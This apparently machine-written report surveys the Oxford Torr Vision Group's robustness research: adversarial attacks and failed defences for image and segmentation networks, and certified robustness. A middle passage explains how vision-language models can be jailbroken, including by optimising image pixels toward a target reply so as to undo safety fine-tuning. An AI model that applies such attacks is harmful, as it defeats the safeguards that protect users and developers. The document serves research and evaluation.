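# The Torr Vision Group at Oxford: from certified image robustness to attacks on vision-language models and the study of safety training

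## The Oxford group and the basic ideas of adversarial robustness

The Torr Vision Group is a machine-learning research group in the Department of Engineering Science at the University of Oxford. It began in computer vision, which extracts information from images, and now lists AI safety and AI for science as its two areas of application. Much of its safety work concerns adversarial robustness, which is how well a model's output holds up when someone deliberately alters the input to make the model fail. Early work tested image classifiers, because a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Researchers have since applied the same methods to chatbots that accept pictures and to programs that operate a computer for their user. The group has published on both kinds of system, so readers can use its papers to check how much of what vision researchers learned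 still holds for language models.

### People, partners and papers

The Torr Vision Group started in 2005 as the Brookes Vision Group at Oxford Brookes University. Its leader, Philip Torr, earned his doctorate at the University of Oxford and spent six years at Microsoft Research before becoming a professor at Brookes, according to his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative biography, *Philip Torr*. He returned to the University of Oxford as a full professor in 2013, and the group moved there the same year. It currently lists four senior researchers, nine research fellows and 21 graduate students. Robustness is only one of its research topics, and the 448 publications it lists range from object tracking to generating illustrated stories.

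The Torr Vision Group's website describes two areas of safety work. The first is preventing generative models from producing harmful content, whether on their own or because outsiders have hijacked them. The group says it is developing certification methods that would give guarantees against unsafe behaviour, an aim carried over from its work on image classifiers. The second area is the safety of agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks such as controlling an operating system or a web application. The group argues that safety is easier to reason about in concrete use cases. The topics it lists (red teaming, guardrails, security, robustness, explainability) put it closer to computer security than to the branch of AI safety concerned with what goals a future system might acquire.

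Adel Bibi, the second researcher whose name recurs throughout this work, came to Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher in October 2020 from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, where he had just finished his doctorate. He is now a Senior Researcher, according to the University of Oxford's *Adel Bibi*. He leads a research programme on the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and of the agents that developers build on them. One of its projects, described in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers secure major international funding for AI safety and cybersecurity*, is a collaboration on agent safety with Bernard Ghanem, a KAUST professor. Ghanem co-wrote more than two dozen of the 68 Bibi papers listed in *Bibi, Adel* on ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine-learning publications. Ghanem, Bibi and Torr also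 co-wrote several 2022 papers on certified image classifiers.

A second partner is Five AI, a self-driving company that says Bosch bought it in 2022. Torr's professorial chair is named after Five AI. Puneet Dokania, who supervises much of the group's work on robustness, describes himself as a senior researcher in the Torr Vision Group and an employee of Bosch by way of Five AI. The company's research list includes some of the group's papers, among them *Make Some Noise*, the 2022 work on reducing the computation needed for adversarial training, and the 2024 study *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*.

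The third connection is to Munich. Jindong Gu received his doctorate there in 2022 under Volker Tresp and joined the Oxford group that November. Gu says he has also worked part-time at Google DeepMind since 2023. Tresp remains a frequent co-author. *SegPGD*, a paper they wrote with Torr on a segmentation attack, was accepted at a conference in July 2022, four months before Gu moved to Oxford, but the Torr Vision Group includes it in its publication list.

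This report counts a paper as the group's if Torr is an author, or if Bibi is an author and wrote it after moving to Oxford. "The group" therefore means Torr, Bibi and the students, postdocs and outside partners who publish with them. This broad definition includes work led by people elsewhere, and credit for a joint paper belongs to every institution involved.

### How a gradient step changes an answer

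An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong or attacker-chosen output. A toy classifier shows why such inputs exist. Its input is an image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog".

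The gradient of the score is the list of rates at which the score rises as each pixel gets brighter. For this classifier it is simply the list of weights. An attacker who wants "dog" therefore darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, here by 0.05 each:

| Pixel | Weight | Original brightness | Altered brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
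| 2 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| **Score** | | **0.30 (cat)** | **−0.05 (dog)** |

The score falls by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 0.35, which is just enough to flip the label. The direction of the change is crucial. Of the sixteen ways to move all four pixels up or down by 0.05, only this one flips the label.

The effect grows with the size of the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a linear classifier gave them weights of equal size, a step that followed the gradient's signs would shift the score about 388 times as far as a typical step of the same size with random signs. The aligned contributions add up in proportion to the number of inputs, while random ones largely cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. A classifier can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still fail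 when a tiny change is chosen to mislead it.

### Budgets, norms and the standard attacks

To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make to an input. They measure that change with a norm. If an attacker changes four values by 0.05 each, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.05, the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, 0.1. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 0.2. ℓ0, loosely called a norm, is the number of values changed, four.

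A budget is meaningful only if its norm is specified. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows the attack above, but an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 would rule out every successful attack on this image, because the nearest input classified as "dog" is about 0.077 away in ℓ2 distance. Papers on image classifiers often use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. This choice assumes that such a small change preserves the picture's meaning and therefore its correct label.

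The single step in the example is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2014. For a neural network the attacker works with the loss $L$, the number that training tries to lower and that measures how far the network's output $f(x)$ falls from the correct label $y$. FGSM raises it:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

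Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label replaces $y$ with that label and steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss.

On the toy classifier FGSM is the best possible ℓ∞ attack, because the gradient is the same everywhere. A deep network bends: its gradient at the original image may be a poor guide by the time the attacker has gone the full distance ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made a standard test in 2017, deals with this by taking many small steps of size α and recomputing the gradient at each:

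$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ returns the image to the budget whenever a step overshoots it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Attackers commonly start from a random point inside the budget and restart several times, since one run can get stuck.

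Both methods need the model's gradients. An attack with access to the target's weights and gradients is called a white-box attack, and one without that access is called a black-box attack. A black-box attacker can send the model many inputs and infer from the outputs which changes to the input help the attack. The attacker can also run PGD on a different model whose weights are available and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it works on a model, prompt or screen it was not optimised for. Transfer matters a great deal in practice because the companies behind many widely used models do not release the weights.

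### Surviving attacks and proving robustness

The usual empirical defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the resulting images. Formally, training looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the worst change δ within the budget, and the outer minimization is ordinary training against that change, averaged over the data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with PGD or FGSM. Ten steps of PGD add ten gradient computations to every update, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. FGSM adds only one, which is why researchers have remained interested in single-step training even though its attack is weaker.

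If the trained network then withstands PGD, this shows only that PGD failed with those steps and restarts, and a better attack may still succeed. With the toy classifier, an evaluator who picked five of the sixteen sign patterns at random would miss the harmful one 11 times in 16 and could wrongly report that the classifier is robust at 0.05. A defence can also make an attack fail by accident, for instance by making gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. A serious evaluation therefore includes an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat the defence using knowledge of how it works.

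A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated set can change the model's output in a stated way, so it holds however skilled the attacker is. For the toy classifier, if no pixel changes by more than ε, the score cannot change by more than 7ε. The label therefore stays "cat" under every attack with ε below 0.3/7, or about 0.043, which is called the certified radius. Deep networks are harder to certify. The available proofs tend to require a lot of computation, give radii much smaller than the true ones, or apply to a modified classifier, as in randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a radius from how strongly the results agree. A certificate also covers only the stated set, so a proof about small pixel changes does not cover a rotated image. Nor does it show that the original prediction was correct.

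### Models that read images and write text

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. In a common design, an image encoder cuts the image into squares, so an image of 336 by 336 pixels yields 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder often comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each square, and a smaller network converts these vectors into the kind the language model uses for tokens, which are words and word fragments. The language model receives the image's vectors and the prompt's vectors as one sequence and writes its reply one token at a time.

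For an attacker the useful property of this chain is that every stage has a gradient. The attacker can pick a target reply $y_1, \dots, y_n$, take as loss the model's reluctance to produce it given the prompt $q$,

$$L(\delta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p\big(y_t \mid x+\delta,\; q,\; y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\big)$$

and lower that loss by changing the pixels. This is PGD with a sentence in place of a label. Text offers no such smooth path. A word is in the prompt or it is not, nobody can shift it by 0.05, and an attacker who works on the text alone has to search through replacements.

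Such an attacker often wants to undo safety fine-tuning, the training after pretraining that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text of all sorts, including dangerous instructions. Developers then train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, or on pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked the better one. This makes the model more likely to refuse requests like those in the training data. As with adversarial training, the procedure does not prove that the model will also refuse harmful requests in an unfamiliar form.

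A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output that its developers trained it to refuse. As with an adversarial example, the attacker holds the model fixed and searches for an input that exploits a gap between the behaviour that training rewarded and the behaviour the developers wanted, and gradients can guide the search. But it is harder to judge whether a jailbreak has succeeded. The toy classifier had one right answer, "cat", whereas a harmful request has many acceptable replies, from a curt refusal to a sympathetic explanation, and many unacceptable ones that differ in how much real help they give.

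Whether an attack succeeded is therefore a matter of judgement. Some studies search the reply for stock phrases of refusal, while others ask people or a second model to grade it. A reply that opens with agreement and then turns into nonsense would count as a success in the phrase search, but graders should mark it as a failure. Attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that succeed, are therefore not directly comparable between studies that use different tests.

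The perturbation budget also means something different for chatbots. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot in their own session doesn't need to hide the attack, so they can upload an image of pure static or type a page of gibberish. A small ε is a realistic limit mainly when the image must look normal to another person, for example when an attacker posts an innocent-looking picture for someone else's model to read.

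## 2017 to 2023: attacks on vision networks and defences put to stronger tests

Early research on adversarial examples mostly concerned classifiers that give one label to a whole image. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel, which a driverless car can use to tell where the road ends and the pavement begins. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, presented what they believed was the first rigorous evaluation of attacks on such networks. Several findings about classifiers did not hold for segmentation, and some apparent defences failed once the attacker took them into account. Over the next seven years, other teams also attacked defences and training methods that the group had proposed, and the measured robustness fell, in some cases to zero.

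### Attacks on networks that label every pixel

Arnab and colleagues tested eight network designs on Pascal VOC, a set of internet photographs labelled with 21 classes, and Cityscapes, a set of road scenes from car-mounted cameras labelled with 19. The main attacks were FGSM and an iterative attack that works much like PGD but steps towards the label the network gives the lowest probability. The ℓ∞ budget ranged from 0.25 to 32 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

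The standard score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). For the class "car", it is the number of pixels that the network correctly labels as car, divided by the number that are car in either the network's output or the correct answer. If a picture has 100 car pixels and the network finds 80 of them but also labels 20 road pixels as car, the IoU is 80/120, or 67%. Averaging over the classes gives the mean IoU (mIoU). Because the networks differed in accuracy before any attack, Arnab and colleagues mostly reported the IoU ratio, which is a network's IoU under attack divided by its IoU on clean images.

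Earlier work on classifiers, which varied the number of filters in each layer of a single design, had suggested that small networks are the easiest to fool. That would be a problem for the lightweight models that run on embedded hardware. Arnab and colleagues compared different designs and found that E-Net, with 1.5 MB of parameters, was about as vulnerable on Cityscapes as Dilated-Net, with 512.6 MB. Dilated-Net did better only against single-step attacks with a budget of 4 or more, which is roughly where people begin to notice the change. Removing a module that improves Dilated-Net's accuracy on clean images also made it slightly more robust.

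Residual connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, seemed to help. E-Net has them and Dilated-Net does not, but the authors could not explain the effect. The two networks also differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows only that a small network need not be less robust than a large one. PSPNet was the most accurate network on clean VOC images, but Deeplab v2, which analyses each image at three sizes, had a higher IoU under attack at every budget.

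The two datasets also gave different results. At a budget of 32, FGSM left PSPNet with 27.9% of its original IoU on VOC but only 2.5% on Cityscapes, and Dilated-Net with 12.2% and 2.8%. At large budgets on Cityscapes, single-step FGSM did more damage than the iterative attack, even though the iterative attack searches a much larger set of images. Arnab and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause, since Cityscapes scenes vary less. But the iterative attack may have performed badly. In a 2019 checklist, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues describe a single-step attack beating a multi-step one as a warning sign that an evaluation overstates robustness. The comparison is also imperfect because FGSM only pushed pixels away from the correct label, while the iterative attack aimed at one specific wrong label.

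### Defences that failed against informed attackers

An adversarial image depends on precise pixel values, so changing those values can spoil the attack. Arnab and colleagues tried JPEG compression, blurring, random colour shifts and conversion to greyscale on images before passing them to Deeplab v2, choosing the settings at random each time. These changes altered the IoU on clean images by about two points at most and sharply weakened the iterative attack.

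They then assumed an attacker who knew about the defence. This attacker applies the transformation ten times with different random settings and steps along the average of the ten gradients. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful gradient. The attacker therefore treats compression as if it left the image unchanged, but only when calculating the gradient. The table gives the mIoU on VOC at a budget of 8.

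| Transformation before the network | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 47.7% | 19.7% |
| Blur | 43.5% | 18.4% |
| Colour shifts | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Greyscale | 25.2% | 13.6% |

The ordinary attack left 15.5% when no transformation was used. Knowing the defence therefore let an attacker remove most of the benefit of compression and blurring, and all of the benefit of the colour changes.

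Keeping the transformation secret would not have been safe either. The network with JPEG compression fell to 17.2% under an attack built for colour shifts, lower than under the attack built for JPEG compression itself. Some guesses failed, such as the attack built for JPEG compression, which left the greyscale version at 50.0%. But a defender cannot control what an attacker guesses. Arnab and colleagues invoked Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. They pointed out that many recently proposed defences had never been tested against an attack designed with knowledge of them.

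Many segmentation systems already included another apparent defence, a conditional random field (CRF), which encourages nearby, similar-looking pixels to take the same label. A network with a CRF resisted FGSM better than the same network without one. This was because the CRF raised the network's average confidence from 95.2% to 99.1%, which made the loss so small that its gradient was of little use to an attacker, an effect called gradient masking. Smoothing was not the cause, since stronger smoothing did not increase the resistance. Adversarial changes computed on the network without the CRF did more damage to the network with it than a direct attack did. The CRF also did not weaken attacks aimed at a specific wrong label, because a network that confidently rejects that label has a large loss for it and hence a strong gradient.

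Attacks transferred much less successfully between unrelated networks. At a budget of 8, the iterative attack reduced the network FCN8 to 15.2% of its original IoU when it used FCN8's own gradients. The best iterative attack computed on Deeplab v2 left FCN8 at 78.5%, while FGSM transferred somewhat better and left it at 65.4%. An attack computed on half-size images had no measurable effect on Deeplab v2 at full size, but one computed on three sizes together worked almost as well at each size as an attack made for that size alone. In 2021 Gu, Torr and colleagues described a way to make segmentation attacks transfer more easily, and transfer came up again with vision-language models.

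### The anti-adversary layer

Four years after the segmentation study, Torr, Bibi and partners at KAUST and Facebook proposed another defence that alters the input. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, started from the observation that an attack works by lowering a classifier's confidence in the correct label. Their anti-adversary layer does the opposite. It takes the label $\hat{y}$ that the classifier gives to the incoming image $x$, and then builds a change γ that raises the classifier's confidence in that label:

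$$\gamma_{k+1} = \gamma_k - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\gamma} L(f(x+\gamma_k), \hat{y})\big), \qquad \gamma_0 = 0$$

The classifier then labels $x+\gamma$ instead of $x$. In most experiments the layer took two steps with α = 0.15. Developers can add the layer to a trained classifier without retraining, and it hardly affects accuracy on clean images because it only reinforces the label the classifier has already chosen.

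Alfarra and colleagues tested the layer on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. At a budget of 8/255, the best adversarially trained classifier labelled 60.53% of the attacked images correctly on its own and 79.21% with the layer. They reported an average gain of about 19 points across five classifiers. The layer also seemed to help against black-box attacks that estimate the gradient from a classifier's confidence scores. Under one of these, an ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy rose from 4.8% to 72.7% with the layer.

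A theorem about the SimBA attack supported the black-box results. SimBA tries changing the image in one direction and in the opposite direction, then keeps whichever change hurts the classifier more. SimBA never succeeds if the layer moves the image back along the same direction at least as far as the attack moved it, and it needs more queries if the layer moves the image back by less. The proof applies only to attacks that follow this procedure.

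An image that fools the original classifier also fools one protected by an anti-adversary layer. In the earlier toy example, the attack lowered the score of a cat picture from 0.30 to −0.05, which changed the label to "dog". The layer would start from the label "dog" and push the score further below zero. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged this limitation but argued that an attacker with full knowledge of the defence was the least realistic case, because many commercial services reveal only a model's predictions.

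A better black-box test refuted that argument. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined the layer and eight other defences that run extra optimisation each time they classify an image. They used RayS, an attack that uses only the classifier's final label. With 10,000 queries per image, accuracy fell to 66.6% both with and without the layer. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks, but had measured 86.0% in both cases, close to the 88.0% on clean images. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign that the earlier team had used the attack incorrectly or stopped it too soon. They also attacked the original classifier using its gradients and passed the resulting images to the protected one. Accuracy was 63.7% for both classifiers.

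The layer obstructs attacks that rely on confidence scores because it makes the classifier highly confident almost everywhere, which flattens the loss. But it gives no protection against an attacker who uses the predicted labels instead, and it made classification about eight times slower in these tests. The 79.21% figure reflected the limits of AutoAttack against this design.

The other defences in the study did little better. All nine papers had overstated how robust their defences were. One method's accuracy fell from a reported 69.71% to 33.7%, and another's from 51.02% to 3.7%. Four of the defences weakened a classifier that was already robust.

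Part of the problem was that AutoAttack, the standard software, returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example. Some researchers had run it on an undefended classifier and then passed the output to the defended one, so many of the supposedly adversarial images were unaltered. For one of these defences, Croce and colleagues kept the most damaging change they had found for each image, even if it had not fooled the undefended classifier. The defence's measured accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%, slightly below the undefended classifier's 53.9%.

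No single attack was the most effective against all nine defences. Croce and colleagues therefore recommended starting with attacks that fool the undefended model, adding different kinds of black-box attacks, and then designing an adaptive attack for the specific defence. The last step matters because a defence may pass a fixed test by exploiting an assumption in the test, which only someone who studies the defence is likely to discover. Because even a careful evaluator can miss an attack, some researchers turned to certificates.

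### SegPGD and the search for robust segmentation

Adversarial training has resisted attacks better than defences that alter the input, at least for image classifiers. It is harder to apply to segmentation because a strong attack has to change the labels of more than 100,000 pixels at once, and training needs a new attack for every batch of images.

Ordinary PGD is inefficient at this because it follows the gradient of the average loss over all pixels. If the network gives a pixel's correct label a probability of $p$, the loss changes with that label's score at a rate of $1-p$. This rate is 0.01 for a pixel that the network labels correctly with 99% confidence, but 0.99 for one whose correct label has a probability of 1%. Pixels that the network already mislabels therefore drive much of each PGD update.

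Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, corrected for this by splitting the loss into two parts. With $N$ pixels in the image, $P^T$ the set that the network labels correctly and $P^F$ the set that it labels wrongly, the attack follows

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{j \in P^T} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{k \in P^F} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. In a 20-step attack, λ is 0 at the first step, so the attack ignores pixels that are already wrong. It rises to 0.25 by step 11 and 0.475 by step 20, when the two kinds of pixel count almost equally. The increase is necessary because pixels that the attack neglects for too long can return to their correct labels. Gu and colleagues ran PGD and SegPGD on eight networks, and SegPGD brought the mIoU lower with the same number of steps.

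They also used SegPGD for adversarial training, leaving half of each batch clean. They mainly compared it with DDC-AT, an earlier training method that had looked robust under weak attacks. A PSPNet trained with DDC-AT scored 75.89% mIoU on clean VOC images, 28.46% under ten steps of PGD and 10.51% under 100 steps. Under the same 100-step attack, SegPGD training scored 14.49% with three training steps and 19.23% with seven, while ordinary PGD training scored 13.89% and 16.97%. The extra training steps therefore helped more than the new loss. On Cityscapes, SegPGD was far better than PGD with three training steps (13.04% against 3.95%) but barely ahead with seven (23.13% against 22.8%). DDC-AT scored 12.97%, almost level with three-step SegPGD.

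Even these modest figures were too high. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, built a stronger test called SEA from three attacks. The first uses a loss whose gradient approaches zero as a pixel becomes confidently misclassified. The second removes misclassified pixels from the loss, and the third does the same but gives more weight to rare classes to lower the mIoU. Each attack runs for 300 steps, starting with twice the permitted budget and then shrinking it, because an attack confined to the final budget from the start can get stuck. SEA keeps the most damaging result.

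The gap between SegPGD and SEA depended on the network and the perturbation budget. At 8/255, SegPGD left the DDC-AT network with 2.1% of its pixels correct, and SEA left it with none. On a more robust network that Croce and colleagues trained themselves, the results at 4/255 were almost identical, with 88.7% of pixels correct under SegPGD and 88.6% under SEA. At 12/255 the figures were 45.3% and 28.1%, so an evaluation that relied on SegPGD would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness at that budget.

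SEA could not settle how robust the group's own trained networks were, because Gu and colleagues had not released them. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, retrained them using the published code. They ran ten attacks on every image at a budget of 8/255, including the SEA attacks and two of their own, and kept the worst result. Every network that had trained on half-clean, half-adversarial batches collapsed to about half a percent of pixels correct or less. When Halmosi and colleagues trained on adversarial images alone, some robustness returned, as their results for PSPNet on Cityscapes show:

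| Training | Pixels correct, clean | Pixels correct, attacked | mIoU, clean | mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.09% | 0.00% | 66.28% | 0.00% |
| SegPGD, half adversarial | 91.77% | 0.01% | 59.71% | 0.01% |
| PGD, all adversarial | 83.83% | 51.45% | 32.74% | 16.37% |
| SegPGD, all adversarial | 83.32% | 69.84% | 31.19% | 20.29% |

SegPGD still beat PGD as a training attack in the last two rows, so that part of the original claim has some independent support, but the claim that half-adversarial training gives a robust network has none. The networks that were robust also lost about half their mIoU on clean images. Halmosi and colleagues tested only these two proportions of adversarial images and did not explain why half-adversarial training fails.

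The retrained networks may not match the originals exactly. On clean VOC images, the PSPNet retrained with SegPGD scored 51.59% mIoU, against 67.53% for DDC-AT. Gu and colleagues had reported almost equal scores for the two. Halmosi and colleagues say they could reproduce the published values when they followed the original evaluation procedures. The DDC-AT networks tested were the originals, and they failed just as completely.

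Pixel counts can also hide a failure on small objects. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the VOC validation images, so a network can get most pixels right and still miss the objects in the picture. The usual mIoU has a similar weakness, because it pools the pixels of each class across all images and large objects dominate the total. Halmosi and colleagues also calculated the score for each image and averaged the results. For the smaller of two robust networks from the SEA study, the usual mIoU fell from 72.09% to 32.79% under attack, while the per-image average fell from 74.07% to 13.20%. In one of their examples, the attack removed small birds from the output but left most of a large bird.

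### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training, according to estimates cited by Gu and colleagues. Single-step training with FGSM avoids most of the extra computation, but it can fail abruptly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. The network at first becomes robust to both FGSM and PGD. Then, within a few updates, its accuracy against PGD drops to nearly zero while its accuracy against FGSM stays high.

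The network has in effect learned to defeat only one attack, FGSM. Its loss becomes sharply curved around the training images, so the gradient at the original image no longer points towards images that would fool the network. FGSM uses only that gradient and misses those images, while PGD still finds them. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore not reveal the problem.

Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter found in 2020 that starting FGSM from a random point inside the budget could prevent the collapse. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion showed the same year that the collapse still happened at larger budgets. They proposed GradAlign, which penalises a network when its gradients at neighbouring points point in different directions. GradAlign worked, but it used up much of the time that single-step training was supposed to save.

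*Make Some Noise*, the group's 2022 paper on cheaper training, offered a simpler remedy called N-FGSM. It first adds random noise η to the image, then takes one FGSM step from the noisy image:

$$x_{adv} = x + \eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x+\eta), y)\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{U}(-k\varepsilon, k\varepsilon)$$

Unlike earlier methods, N-FGSM does not clip the perturbed image to within ε of the original, and the noise itself may exceed that budget. With noise of up to 2ε and a step of ε, a pixel can end up 3ε from its original value. Pau de Jorge, Bibi, Torr and their co-authors reported that combining strong noise with no clipping prevented the collapse at large budgets. The method still needs only one attack gradient per update. They also reported that it matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness and trained about three times as fast.

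In 2023 many of the same researchers, with Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez, investigated the cause of catastrophic overfitting by inducing it. They added a feature to the training images that depended on the label, which gave the network an easy way to classify clean images but was not enough to make it robust. Catastrophic overfitting then appeared at much smaller budgets. Both the data and the size of the budget can therefore trigger it, so a remedy that works on a few standard datasets may not work on others.

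Adversarial training with little compute has been even harder for segmentation than for classification. Gu and colleagues found that single-step attacks fool too few pixels to be useful for training. Croce and colleagues trained a segmentation network on VOC with two-step attacks for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and it got only 2.6% of pixels right when attacked at 4/255. A similar schedule is enough for classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training for 300 epochs raised the segmentation network's accuracy to 86.5%. Starting from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, rather than an ordinary one, raised it to 86.7% in only 50 epochs. Such classifiers are freely available, so developers can build on one and avoid most of the extra training.

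## 2018 to 2023: certified robustness for image classifiers

The anti-adversary layer and DDC-AT both looked robust until another team built a better attack. A certificate cannot fail this way because it is a proof. Torr and his co-authors first worked on exact verification, which analyses a network case by case and is too slow for large networks. From 2020 the group turned to randomized smoothing, which works with networks of any size but certifies a modified classifier, and only with high probability. Several of the group's papers tried to enlarge the region that smoothing can certify. Their central idea was to choose the noise separately for each image, but this faced a serious mathematical objection.

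### Exact verification by branch and bound

Many image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once a verifier fixes which side of zero every unit's input falls on, the rest of the network is linear and its worst case is easy to find. But thirty units whose inputs could fall on either side give more than a billion combinations, and image networks have many thousands of units.

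Branch and bound tries to settle many cases at once. Rudy Bunel, Torr, Pawan Kumar and their co-authors developed it for neural networks in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2018) and a longer paper in 2020. A very small network shows the idea. Suppose its score for "cat" is

$$s(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

and the attacker can choose any $x$ between −1 and 1. The verifier first looks for a guaranteed minimum, the "bound". The simplest one treats the two units separately. Each can output at most 1, so the score cannot fall below −0.5. That leaves open the possibility of a negative score, which would mean "dog".

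The verifier then "branches" by splitting the problem at $x = 0$. For positive $x$ the second unit outputs zero, so the score is $1.5 - x$, which is at least 0.5. The same lower bound holds for negative $x$, so the label is "cat" for every permitted input. On a real network, the verifier keeps splitting the parts whose bounds are inconclusive and drops the parts it has proved safe. It stops early if it finds a real adversarial example.

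Bunel and his co-authors showed that several existing verifiers from different fields were forms of branch and bound. This let them combine the best components, and they reported a speed-up of two orders of magnitude. The 2020 paper added a better rule for choosing which ReLU to split, which matters for images because splitting the input pixel by pixel quickly becomes impractical.

Even so, the number of cases grew too fast for the networks people used in practice. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020), which Torr co-wrote, put the limit for exact methods at about three hidden layers. Faster methods that gave approximate bounds still needed too much computation to be used during training.

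### How randomized smoothing gives a radius

Smoothing works without analysing the network. The base classifier $f$ labels many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to its pixels, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ assigns the leading label A to a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability that it assigns the runner-up B.

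An attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof therefore looks for the classifier that would suffer most from this move while still giving the observed vote shares at the original image. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two probability distributions apart, this worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Only the noise along δ then matters, and it follows an ordinary bell curve. A's share of the vote can fall no lower than

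$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. By the same reasoning, B's share can rise no higher than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The label is safe until the two shares meet, which happens at the certified radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

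Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this result in 2019. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the method works for networks of any size.

With only two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the radius simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. More noise increases the first factor but usually reduces the second, because the base classifier makes more mistakes. For one image the results might look like this:

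| Noise level σ | Vote share $p_A$ | $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The middle setting is best here. An image that still won 99% of the votes at σ = 1 would have a radius of 2.33 and would do best with heavy noise, but an image close to the boundary between two classes might be misclassified at that setting.

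These radii are small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 alters each value by about 2.3 steps on the 256-level brightness scale. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the same change alters each value by a third of a step. The attacks in the previous section, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, could move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.74 in ℓ2 distance. The certificate also covers attacks that concentrate the whole 0.5 on a few pixels.

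### The costs of noise

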